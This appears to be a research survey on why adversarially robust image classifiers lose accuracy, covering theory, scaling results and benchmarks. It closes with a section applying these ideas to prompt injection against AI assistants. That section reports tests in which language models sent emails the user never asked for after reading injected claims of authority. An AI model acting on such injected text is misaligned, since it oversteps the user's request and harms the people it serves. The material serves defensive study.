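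For attacks measured by straight-line distance, they compared this optimum with the best networks whose robustness is mathematically guaranteed. On CIFAR-10, those networks had 60% robust error against changes of size 1.0 and 80% against changes of size 2.0. On MNIST, they had 27% at 1.52 and 44% at 2.0. The lowest possible error was zero in all four cases. Like the distances above, these zeros apply only to the images in the dataset, not to new ones. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) has since extended such calculations to cross-entropy, the error measure that most training minimises, but an optimum calculated from a sample still has the same limitation.

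So the counterexample shows that robust networks don't lose accuracy on these benchmarks because the attacker makes images in the dataset indistinguishable. Together with the evidence from human vision, it makes missing information unlikely to be the main cause of the loss for photographs at the usual attack sizes. The cause could still be a need for more data, a more complex classifier, more computation or a better training method.

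### What trained networks do instead

To find out why real networks fall short, Yang and colleagues measured how smooth they are, using the largest change in a network's output that they could produce per unit of change in the pixels. On CIFAR-10 they found the following (the robust accuracy on training images comes from adding their reported gap to the test figure):

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, test images | Robust accuracy, training images | Sensitivity to changes (lower is smoother) |
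|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 426 |
| Penalty on steep changes | 80.7% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 29 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 93.5% | 26 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 91.2% | 13 |

The more robust networks are much smoother than the ordinary one, but smoothness alone doesn't make a network robust. The network trained with a penalty on steep changes is nearly as smooth as the adversarially trained one but has half the robust accuracy. The adversarially trained network withstands the attack on 93.5% of training images but only 43.5% of test images.

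Yang and colleagues tried to narrow this gap with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorising. On SVHN, it raised the standard accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Since both rose, the network without dropout had not reached a limit on either. On CIFAR-10, the gains were smaller, and dropout slightly lowered robust accuracy for plain adversarial training.

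They also trained networks with the test images included, and reached 100% standard and 99.99% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that this is cheating, but it shows that a standard network is large enough to classify those images both accurately and robustly. It doesn't show whether the network is large enough to represent a rule that also works on new images.

Fitting the training images gets harder as attacks get stronger. On a CIFAR-10 task with only planes, birds and ships, Dai and colleagues could not get a TRADES network's error much below 60% at an attack strength where the optimal error was close to zero. Larger networks helped a little against weaker attacks but not against stronger ones.

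More recent methods have not closed the gap either. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports a network that, in one configuration, classifies 94.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Accuracy falls to 89.0% when an attacker can change each pixel value by one brightness level out of 255, and to 48.3% at eight levels. The radius in Yang's table corresponds to about 27 levels, so the network loses accuracy at changes far too small for the distances between images to make errors unavoidable.

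### Robustness against simplicity

The extra complexity that robustness can require was mild in Nakkiran's row of +1s and −1s, where rounding was enough. For classifiers that skip the rounding and just add up a selection of the numbers, Nakkiran proved that

robust error + (standard error)^γ ≥ 1

where γ is a constant that depends on the strength of the attack. As the standard error approaches zero, the robust error has to approach 100%.

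In his second example, a robust classifier needs far more computation than rounding. Let z be a string of n zeros and ones, and let g be a rule that assigns each string a class, 0 or 1, so irregularly that no short computation predicts it better than guessing. A randomly chosen rule works. The classifier receives z and one extra number, ε·g(z), which reveals the class. Reading that number is enough for perfect standard accuracy. But an attacker who can shift numbers by ε can remove this information, so a robust classifier has to compute g(z) from z, which takes time exponential in n.

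This task meets the separation condition. Two strings from different classes differ by 1 in at least one position, so r is one half, and the distance-based classifier makes no errors under attack for any ε below that. But to measure the distances, the classifier would in effect need a list of all 2ⁿ strings and their classes, which is about 10³⁰ entries for n = 100. Nakkiran admits that a rule this irregular is unlikely to occur in nature, but adds that a rule too hard for networks of the size in use would have the same effect.

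*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves a theorem closer to practice. Even for separated data, a network may need to be exponentially large to be robust on new inputs, while a far smaller one can be robust on the training inputs. That would fit the gap between 93.5% and 43.5%. The required size is much smaller if the data vary in only a few ways, as many researchers believe photographs do. The paper conjectures that the limited capacity of networks, not the training algorithm, causes the loss of robustness on new images.

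Other experiments suggest that training contributes to the tradeoff. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), the classes form alternating bands along each of several features, with five bands in the simple features and seven in the complex ones. When adversarially trained against weak attacks, a network used only the simple features. Resisting stronger attacks required combining both kinds, but the network then learned nothing useful, with 50% standard and 50% robust accuracy, although a fully robust classifier existed. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that weakening the preference for simple solutions made image classifiers more robust to four gradient-based attacks, while strengthening it could help against a fifth attack of a different kind. Capacity and training probably both contribute, but neither makes a tradeoff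 strictly unavoidable.

### Robust classifiers that are too hard to find

A robust classifier could also exist and run fast, but be practically impossible to learn. Bubeck and colleagues constructed the first such task by hiding two well-separated classes in a few directions of a high-dimensional space. In those directions, the two classes have the same averages, spreads and many further statistics. An algorithm that learns from statistics of the data, as most methods do, including ordinary network training, would need exponentially many measurements to find a robust classifier.

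*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives a simpler version based on cryptography. One class consists of random strings of bits, and the other consists of outputs from a pseudo-random generator, which expands a short random string into a longer one. Assuming that a standard problem in number theory is hard, no efficient algorithm can tell these outputs from random strings without a secret key. The generator can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible strings, so the two classes are separated, with nearly all random strings far from any of its outputs. Each string also comes with an extra number that reveals its class, which makes ordinary learning easy. If an attacker erases that number, an efficient learner without the key can do no better than chance.

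In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) noticed that the known fast classifier for this example tolerates only a small, fixed number of altered bits, even with the key. They solved this with error-correcting codes, which store a message with enough redundancy to recover it after some bits change. In their version, a fast classifier tolerates changes to an eighth of the bits, but learning one is still infeasible.

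They also proved a converse, that any task with an efficient robust classifier that is this hard to learn could serve as the basis of a secret code. That makes such tasks look unlikely outside cryptography. Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if classifying natural images turned out to be useful for encryption. They suggest that where a robust image classifier exists, an efficient algorithm for learning it probably exists too, and researchers just haven't found it yet.

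The converse covers only an extreme kind of hardness, where a single efficient attacker can reduce every efficiently learnable classifier to guessing. Photographs are clearly not that hard, since the best robust network on CIFAR-10 withstands the usual attack on about 75% of images. Going from 75% to 95% might still take an impractical amount of computation, and the theorem doesn't rule that out. These constructions also don't describe a tradeoff in the usual sense, because an efficient learner gains no robustness by giving up standard accuracy.

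### Changes that alter the correct answer

All of the above assumes that a small change to an input doesn't affect the correct answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes that do affect it. For instance, they turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels. A classifier that still labels the altered image "3" has resisted the change but is wrong.

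Their program altered 100 MNIST digits to make each more like the nearest training image of another class, and one of the researchers edited 50 more by hand. Forty people then labelled samples of the results. A digit counted as changed if at least 70% of those who saw it agreed on a new label. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, 21% of the automated images and 26% of the handmade ones counted as changed. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

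They tested a network with a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% robust accuracy against changes of 0.4. Consistent with that guarantee, the network gave the original label for 96% of the automated images, but it matched the human labels on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade ones. Ordinary networks matched the human labels more often. Among the digits that people read differently after changes of up to 0.3, an undefended network matched the new reading on 33%, and a network adversarially trained against changes of that size matched it on none.

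Such networks score well on the benchmark because MNIST is unusually tidy. The digits are centred and straightened, so the in-between shapes that would expose the error rarely occur. Some crude patterns also predict the label better than they should. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and remains one after changes of 0.4, but has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Rotating and shifting the digits during training made the robust networks agree with people more often, though those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

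Choosing a better attack limit doesn't fully solve the problem. Replacing a small object in a photograph can take no more total change than adding noise that nobody notices. If the limit is below that amount, harmless noise may still fool the classifier, and if it is above, the classifier has to ignore the new object. A distance measure that always ranked harmless changes as smaller than meaningful ones would avoid this. But anyone who had one could classify any image perfectly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing the measure is as hard as classifying the images.

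This limits how far Yang's result extends. The radius for MNIST is 0.369, but people read about a quarter of the digits differently after changes of 0.3, so within its guaranteed radius the distance-based classifier would confidently give some answers that people consider wrong. The same may be true for CIFAR-10, where the radius is about 27 brightness levels and Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25 levels reliably fooled human labellers. Researchers normally use attacks about a third of those sizes on these datasets, and the counterexample still holds for those attacks.

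## Do more data and larger models remove the cost?

On photographs, more data and larger models have reduced the accuracy that networks lose by becoming robust, but they haven't eliminated the loss. In the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10, the network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2018 classifies 87% of unaltered images correctly and 44% under attack. The best network of 2024 gets 94% and 74%. The best ordinary network gets 99.5% on unaltered images, and the gap between ordinary and robust networks is much wider on datasets with more classes. This may be partly because networks lack the examples or parameters they need, even when a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists. In some simple settings, extra data provably closes the gap.

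### Why robustness takes more examples

Schmidt and colleagues study a task with two equally common classes, in which each input is a list of d numbers. Positive inputs scatter around a center θ and negative inputs around −θ, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ in every number. The learning algorithm has to estimate θ, and a simple way is to flip the signs of the negative examples and average all n examples. The classifier uses the resulting list of numbers as weights. It multiplies each number in a new input by its weight and labels the input positive if the sum is above zero.

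Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 5. The noise in each example is five times as large as the signal, but a classifier built from a single example still gets more than 99.9% of unaltered inputs right. The errors in its weights are as likely to raise the sum as to lower it, so over 10,000 numbers they mostly cancel, while the small correct contributions add up.

An attacker can stop the errors from cancelling. If the attacker can shift each number by 0.5, the most damaging attack shifts each one in the direction that its weight counts against the right answer. Each weight then does harm in proportion to its size, which is mostly noise. The correct contributions add up to about 10,000, but the attack subtracts about 20,000, so robust accuracy is practically zero. Averaging more examples reduces the noise in the weights. With five examples, the attack subtracts almost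 exactly as much as the correct contributions add. With ten, it subtracts only about 7,500, and robust accuracy is above 99%.

The number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows with the length of the inputs. Schmidt and colleagues set the noise so that one example is just enough for standard accuracy, whatever the input length d. Robust accuracy then takes a number of examples roughly proportional to ε²√d, where ε is the attacker's limit, so inputs 10,000 times as long need about 100 times as many examples. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, no algorithm does much better than chance under attack.

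The proof of that limit uses the best estimate of θ that anyone could make from n examples, called z. Given only those examples, new positive inputs scatter around z and new negative ones around −z. When n is small, every entry of z is close to zero. If all the entries are smaller than ε in magnitude, an attacker can subtract z from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. Both classes then scatter around zero, and no classifier based on those examples can tell them apart.

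This resembles the missing information in Tsipras and colleagues' task, but here more examples supply that information. Someone who knew θ could still classify the attacked inputs, because a shift of 0.5 only halves a signal of 1.

The shortage also depends on the kind of data. In a second task, much like Nakkiran's row of +1s and −1s, a classifier that removes the attack by rounding needs only one example to be robust. MNIST images are nearly black and white, so Schmidt and colleagues gave their networks a fixed layer that does something close to rounding. With this layer, the networks needed far fewer examples to become robust on MNIST, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

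Their other experiments fit the theory. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, they found a gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images, like the one Yang and colleagues found. This gap suggests a shortage of examples, but too small a network could also cause it.

### Examples without labels

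Photographs are cheap, but labelling them is not. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, showed that the extra examples don't need labels. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to guess labels for a much larger set of unlabelled examples.
3. Train a robust classifier on both sets.

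They proved that this works on Schmidt and colleagues' task. If n₀ labelled examples are enough for moderate standard accuracy, adding at least a fixed multiple of n₀ε²√(d/n₀) unlabelled examples raises robust accuracy to 99.9%. Training on labelled examples alone takes a similar total number of examples, but all of them need labels.

The method still works when the guessed labels are wrong fairly often. A wrong label flips an example the wrong way, so it roughly cancels a correctly labelled one. This shortens the estimate of θ but hardly changes its direction, and only the direction affects the classifier's answers. As long as right guesses clearly outnumber wrong ones, more examples keep improving the direction. Irrelevant examples are more of a problem. If only a tenth of the unlabelled data belongs to either class, the method needs ten times as many relevant examples, which means a hundred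 times as much data in total.

For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to the 50,000 labelled ones and used TRADES for the robust training. Their network reached 89.7% standard accuracy and 62.5% robust accuracy, compared with 84.9% and 55.4% for the earlier TRADES network. On SVHN, unlabelled images raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and adding their true labels raised it by at most one more point.

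*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) explains this by splitting robust error, much as Zhang's group did, into ordinary error and how often an attacker can change the classifier's answer. Only ordinary error requires labels to measure.

But the extra photographs also help ordinary networks. When Carmon and colleagues used ordinary training in the third step as well, standard accuracy was 96.4% and robust accuracy was zero. The robust network had the same data, but its standard accuracy was still 6.7 points lower.

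### Correct examples that make a model worse

A shortage of examples explains low robust accuracy more easily than it explains a fall in standard accuracy, because adversarial training adds altered images with correct labels, and it isn't obvious why more correct data would hurt. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that this extra data can lower standard accuracy even when a single rule gives the right answer for every altered and unaltered input.

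In their simplest example, each input is three numbers and the correct answer is x₁ + x₃. An attacker can add 1 to each of the first two numbers while subtracting 1 from the third, which never changes the correct answer. The training set is a single example, (0, 0, 1), with the answer 1.

Many rules fit that example. Like many training methods, the one in this example prefers small weights, and the fitting rule with the smallest weights is x₃. The attack changes the answer this rule gives, so we add the altered example (1, 1, 0), whose correct answer is also 1. The rule with the smallest weights that fits both is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + x₃. The attack can't change its answers, but it wrongly depends on x₂. If x₂ varies much more than x₁ in ordinary inputs, with a variance of 10 instead of 1, this mistake outweighs the benefit of learning something about x₁:

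| Training | Fitted rule | Mean squared error on unaltered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original example only | x₃ | 1.00 |
| Original and altered examples | 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + x₃ | 2.75 |
| Robust self-training | 0.91x₁ + 0.09x₂ + x₃ | 0.09 |

The altered example is correct, but it determines only the sum of the first two weights. The preference for small weights then splits that sum evenly, which is wrong in this case. Enough further examples would determine each weight separately and remove the problem.

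Robust self-training solves this problem with unlabelled inputs, which show that x₂ varies more than x₁. From the rules that the attack can't affect, the method selects the one whose answers on ordinary inputs are closest to the ordinary rule's. Because x₂ varies so much, the selected rule gives it very little weight.

Raghunathan and colleagues proved a general version of this for tasks where the correct answer is a weighted sum of the inputs, without noise. With unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never has a larger standard error than ordinary training, and its robust error equals its standard error. So on these tasks, the tradeoff comes entirely from limited data and from which rule the training method selects among those that fit the data.

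Photographs are not weighted sums, but the CIFAR-10 experiments partly agree. The difference in standard accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as Raghunathan and colleagues increased the number of labelled images. At the usual attack size, they found:

| Training | Uses unlabelled photographs | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
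| Adversarial (method of Mądry and colleagues) | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Robust self-training with the same method | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |

Robust self-training recovered more than half of the standard accuracy that adversarial training had lost. Its accuracy was still 3.4 points below ordinary training without the extra photographs and 4.6 points below ordinary training with them. The guessed labels seem to matter for this recovery. A variant without them, which used the unlabelled photographs only to keep the network's answers stable, had a standard accuracy of 83.2%, slightly below the 84.0% of TRADES without any unlabelled photographs.

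### When robust training helps accuracy

Some kinds of robust training improve standard accuracy, as Goodfellow and colleagues found for handwritten digits. Raghunathan and colleagues tested networks against an attacker who can rotate a CIFAR-10 image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about a tenth of its width. They tried ten random rotations and shifts of each training image and trained on the one the network handled worst. Standard accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9%. Adding unlabelled photographs raised standard accuracy to 95.8% and robust accuracy to 75.1%.

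A likely reason is that real photographs contain tilted and off-center objects, so the altered images resemble ones the network might be given anyway. Random rotations and shifts raised standard accuracy about as much as worst-case ones. Computed noise rarely occurs in ordinary photographs, so training against it helps less with them. Still, robust self-training against small amounts of this noise gave higher standard accuracy than ordinary training without the extra photographs, regardless of the number of labelled images.

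### When more data makes things worse

Min, Chen and Karbasi proved in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) that extra data can also increase the accuracy lost on unaltered inputs through adversarial training. For example, each input might be a single number that averages 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 2. The attacker can shift the number by up to 1.5, which is enough to reverse the difference between the class averages. The classifier can give the number any weight from −1 to 1, and it needs a positive weight to be accurate on unaltered inputs.

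In this setup, adversarial training flips the sign of the number in each negative example, then averages the number over all examples. It gives the number a weight of 1 if the average is above 1.5, −1 if it is below −1.5, and 0 otherwise. The true average is 1, but with few examples the measured average is often above 1.5 by chance, and the classifier then uses the number. Over many training sets, the weight averages 0.30 with one example, 0.11 with 25 and less than 0.01 with 100. With plenty of data, adversarial training reliably gives the number no weight, because the attacker can reverse it.

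This is the same conflict as in the proofs by Tsipras's and Zhang's groups, where the attacker can make one class look like the other. The conflict exists regardless of the amount of data, but more data makes training more effective at trading accuracy for robustness. Min and colleagues proved that more data always helps when the attack is weak compared with the signal. The usual attacks on photographs are probably closer to this weak case, since the gap on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the number of images grows.

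### Smooth models need more parameters

More data may not be enough if the model is too small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, relate a model's size to its smoothness. Let L be the largest change in a model's output per unit of change in its input, so that a smooth model has a small L. If a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples of d numbers each very closely, then, ignoring constants and logarithms,

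L ≥ √(nd/p)

About n parameters are enough for a model to fit n examples, but L is then at least about √d. Fitting them smoothly, with an L that doesn't grow with d, takes about nd parameters. For MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, that would be about 47 million parameters instead of 60,000.

The argument for labels of +1 and −1 goes roughly as follows:

1. In a space with many dimensions, a smooth function has almost the same value nearly everywhere. This comes from the same geometry as the isoperimetric limits on robustness. The chance that one particular function gives the right label for a random example is therefore at most about exp(−d/L²) for at least one of the two labels.
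2. If both labels are common, the chance that this function fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. A model with p parameters can represent only about exp(p) functions that differ noticeably from one another.
4. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², which is the law in another form.

About nd parameters are also enough, because a model of that size can store every training example and place a smooth bump around each one, with a height equal to that example's label.

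The law applies only to models that fit the training labels so closely that they memorise some of the noise in them. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a model could avoid the requirement if its training stopped before that point. So a small model could still be accurate and robust if it learned a simple, smooth rule without fitting the noise. The law also concerns the training examples, and a smooth fit to those doesn't guarantee robustness on new ones.

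In a discussion they call "highly speculative", Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments by Mądry and colleagues on MNIST. Images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so Bubeck and Sellke replace d with an estimate of the number of ways, between 15 and 150. The law then requires one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at three million. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, whereas robustly trained networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. Those networks were far too small if the estimate is right, but the estimate depends on a guess about how many ways the photographs vary.

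The proof also assumes that the data meet a geometric condition and that the parameters aren't extremely large. Theorists are still working on both assumptions, as in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026).

### What scaling has achieved on CIFAR-10

RobustBench runs the same set of attacks on every network it ranks, which makes older and newer results comparable. These attacks are often stronger than those in the original papers. Carmon and colleagues, for example, measured 62.5% robust accuracy for their network, but RobustBench lists it at 59.53%. The table lists some of the leading entries. Its last column compares them with the best ordinary network published by the end of the same year, whose accuracy Bunzel puts at 99.37% for 2019 and 99.50% from 2020 on.

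| Year | Training images added to CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Points behind the best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | None (TRADES) | 84.92% | 53.08% | 14.45 |
| 2019 | 500,000 unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% | 9.68 |
| 2020 | Additional photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% | 8.40 |
| 2021 | 100 million generated images | 88.74% | 66.10% | 10.76 |
| 2023 | 50 million generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% | 6.25 |
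| 2024 | 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% | 5.82 |

Standard and robust accuracy mostly rose together. Better architectures and training methods contributed, but the 2020 entry comes close to isolating the effect of data. Its source, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, also reports results for a network of the same architecture trained without the additional photographs. That network has 85.29% standard and 57.14% robust accuracy, so the photographs came with gains of about 6 and 9 points.

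Real photographs similar to those in CIFAR-10 are in limited supply, so researchers turned to image generators. Gowal and colleagues used 100 million generated images for the 2021 entry, in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*. Two years later, in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang and colleagues did better on both measures with half as many images and the same architecture. The main change was a better diffusion model, which is a type of image generator.

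The table omits the network that Bunzel lists as the most robust, with 75.28% robust accuracy. It is the 2024 network with an added component, MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. RobustBench also records an attack adapted to MeanSparse that cuts robust accuracy to 73.10%. That is slightly below the 73.71% of the same network without MeanSparse, so most or all of the apparent improvement came from a weakness in the standard attacks.

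The gap of 5.82 points overstates the accuracy lost to robustness in one way, because the best ordinary network has a different design from the robust one. Ordinary wide residual networks, which belong to the same family as the robust one, get 95% to 96% in Bunzel's comparison, only about two points more than the robust network. But the gap may also understate the loss, because those ordinary networks didn't have 300 million generated images to learn from. To measure the loss properly, researchers would have to train the same network on the same images with and without attacks, as in the self-training experiments.

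Combining two networks is another way to reduce the loss. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method in the ranking, blends the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one. Its standard accuracy is 95.19%, 1.5 points higher than the best single network's, and its robust accuracy is 69.71%, 4 points lower.

### The predicted ceiling

The best network in the table comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, in which Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far scaling could go. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted the formula

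error = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. E is the error that remains however large both become. B and E also depend on how closely the generated images match real ones. The fitted formula accurately predicted results for two sets of generated images that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit.

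It also showed that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it had. With good generated images, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate. A network trained according to the formula set the 2024 record.

According to the formula, even a network of unlimited size trained on unlimited images of perfect quality would reach only about 90% robust accuracy. Getting close to that would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about a billion times as many as the record network needed. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. They conclude that progress will have to come from better training algorithms and architectures.

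A forecast this far beyond the data could easily be wrong, and it covers only one family of networks on one dataset. It also predicts only robust accuracy, so we can't use it to judge whether the gap in standard accuracy would close.

To find out why the ceiling is below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images on which their best network failed under attack. Three members of the team labelled the altered versions and got about 64% right on average, about 25 points lower than on the unaltered versions. If we assume that people would get the other 7,371 images right, human accuracy on the whole test set is 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

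Some of the attacks seem to have changed what the pictures show. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 images as invalid because too few raters (people and the AI model GPT-4) could recognise the original object. In 39% of these, most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

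The attacker designed the images to fool the network, not the human raters, so the human figure is not a robust accuracy in the usual sense. The three raters, all from the team that built the network, are also a small and possibly biased sample. But the result adds to Tramèr and colleagues' finding that small changes can alter the correct answer. Here the correct answer changed at the usual attack size of eight brightness levels, well inside the radius of 27 that Yang and colleagues measured.

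In preliminary tests, Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks used during training can also produce invalid images. Adversarial training keeps the original label on such an image, so it may teach a network to classify an image as a horse when it no longer looks like one. A better way of limiting attacks might therefore reduce the loss of standard accuracy that comes with robustness, as well as make the test fairer.

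### Datasets with more classes

Scaling has been much less successful on CIFAR-100, which has similar small photographs but 100 classes instead of CIFAR-10's ten. The leading entry in the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-100, from Wang and colleagues, again used 50 million generated images and the same architecture. It has 75.22% standard accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary network has 96.08% standard accuracy. The gap in standard accuracy is therefore about 21 points on CIFAR-100, compared with about 6 on CIFAR-10.

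One possible reason is that finer distinctions between classes rely more on details an attacker can change. Another is that robust training needs more examples of each class than it gets. The comparison doesn't show which is right, but it does mean the small remaining gap on CIFAR-10 is not typical.

ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually test it with attacks half as strong, at four brightness levels. Bunzel found that the ten most robust ImageNet networks average 77.9% standard accuracy, 13.1 points below the best ordinary one. Comparing each robust network with an ordinary one of the same design narrows the differences, though it doesn't remove them:

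| Dataset | Average standard accuracy lost, compared with the same design |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 8.5 points |

These averages include many older networks, so they don't represent the best that is possible today. One robust ImageNet network beat the ordinary network of the same design by 0.39 points. However, Bunzel took some of the ordinary networks' results from the original training recipes, which newer recipes improve on, so part of that advantage may not come from robustness.

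Newer methods have made modest gains. *Generalist++* (2025) combines ordinary and adversarial training. Compared with adversarial training alone, it raised one common ImageNet network's standard accuracy from 64.02% to 65.48% and its robust accuracy by 0.92 points. For a wider network, standard accuracy rose by only 0.24 points. The attacks used during training had three steps instead of ten because adversarial training on ImageNet takes so much computation.

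*Double Visual Defense* (2025) starts adversarial training earlier, while a model first learns to match pictures with captions, and repeats it while the model learns to answer questions about pictures. The paper reports high robustness to altered images while "maintaining broad usefulness and helpfulness".

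## Which of these arguments carry over to injected instructions?

The impossibility proofs carry over only where the trust label and the trusted text fail to settle what the model should do. An image classifier has nothing like a trust label, because an attacker can alter every pixel it receives. Someone who plants a command in a web page can write anything there but can't change the label that marks the page as tool output. The two problems differ in other ways too, and not all of them make injections easier to resist:

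| Premise | Altered photographs | Injected instructions |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may change | Every pixel, by a small amount | Any wording, at any length, but only inside untrusted text |
| Whether the right answer survives the change | In most cases, at the usual attack sizes | Usually, unless the right action depends on something the untrusted text asserts |
| A signal the attacker can't alter | None | The trust label and all the trusted text |
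| Training data | Real photographs are in limited supply, and generated ones only partly replace them | Programs can generate conflicts in almost any number |
| Starting point | Usually an untrained network | A model that already follows instructions |

### An attacker with unlimited wording

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that researchers almost never limit how much an attacker may change a text. They also consider a defence's effect on helpfulness harder to measure than before, because language models have an open-ended range of tasks instead of a classifier's single task.

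Arguments based on distance, whether for or against a tradeoff, don't carry over when there is no limit on the attack, because an attacker who can rewrite a whole web page can turn any page into any other. The geometric limits of Fawzi's and Shafahi's groups concern small changes. So does the counterexample of Yang and colleagues, which relied on images of different classes being far apart.

Whether the tradeoff is unavoidable depends instead on which parts of the input the attacker can't change. Let T be those parts, which are the labels, the system message and the user's request, and let u be the untrusted text. Since the attacker can replace u with anything, they can make any two situations with the same T look identical to the model, like the indistinguishable pairs that Bhagoji's group described for images. If the two situations require different actions, no model can get both right.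 But if T alone determines which actions are appropriate, no such pairs exist, and nothing in principle prevents a model from being both secure and helpful.

A secure model's output still has to depend on u. If an email is altered, its summary should change, but the task should still be summarising. Tramèr and colleagues found image classifiers whose labels stayed the same after changes to the image that should have altered them. The equivalent here is a loss of fidelity, such as a summary that doesn't reflect a change in the email.

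### Cases that the label does not settle

The label alone is not always enough to determine how the assistant should treat a piece of text, as an example in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) shows. A company's system message forbids the assistant to share project details with outsiders, and an email from outside asks when the next model will be released. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the assistant should just report the question. If the user wants it to respond to new emails, it has to treat the question as a request and handle it without breaking the company's rule. The email and its label are identical in both cases, but the user's request differs and the attacker can't alter it, so T still determines how the assistant should treat the email.

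*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes a harder case. Someone emails to ask for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The model should pay only if the approval is real, but nothing in T shows whether it is. A model that ignores such claims will hold up legitimate refunds, and one that believes them will pay fraudulent ones. The paper's theorem about such cases applies only if the model cannot check the claim.

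Models also make mistakes when T gives a fairly clear answer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant on 4,200 pairs of business emails. One email in each pair claimed that the assistant already had authority to act, and the other only made an ordinary request. When the user had asked only for a summary, the assistant should not have sent any email. Llama-3.3-70B sent one in 54% of cases with a claim of authority and 50% of cases without. SecAlign-70B, a version of the same model trained to resist injections, sent one in 88% and 85% of cases. When the user had asked for replies, both models sent them more than 97% of the time.

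The system message also allowed actions that matched verifiable company policy, which may have confused the models. But they could read the user's request, so missing information is not a good explanation for error rates this high.

### An illustration with the trust label as the strong feature

How much the trust label can help depends on how often it is correct. The calculation below is this report's own illustration, not a published result. It reuses the task of Tsipras and colleagues, in which the attacker can reverse many weak features but not the one strong feature. Here, the model has to decide whether to carry out an instruction. The strong feature is the trust label, and the weak features are wording and style, such as whether a sentence sounds like something a user would type.

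Suppose the label gives the right decision in 95% of cases. The exceptions include a wiki page whose steps the user asks the model to follow, and a stranger's article, pasted into the user's message, whose commands the model should ignore. A model that relies only on the label is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. To reach 99% without an attack, it has to rely on the wording in most of the exceptions, and its robust accuracy is then at most 19%, as in the original task.

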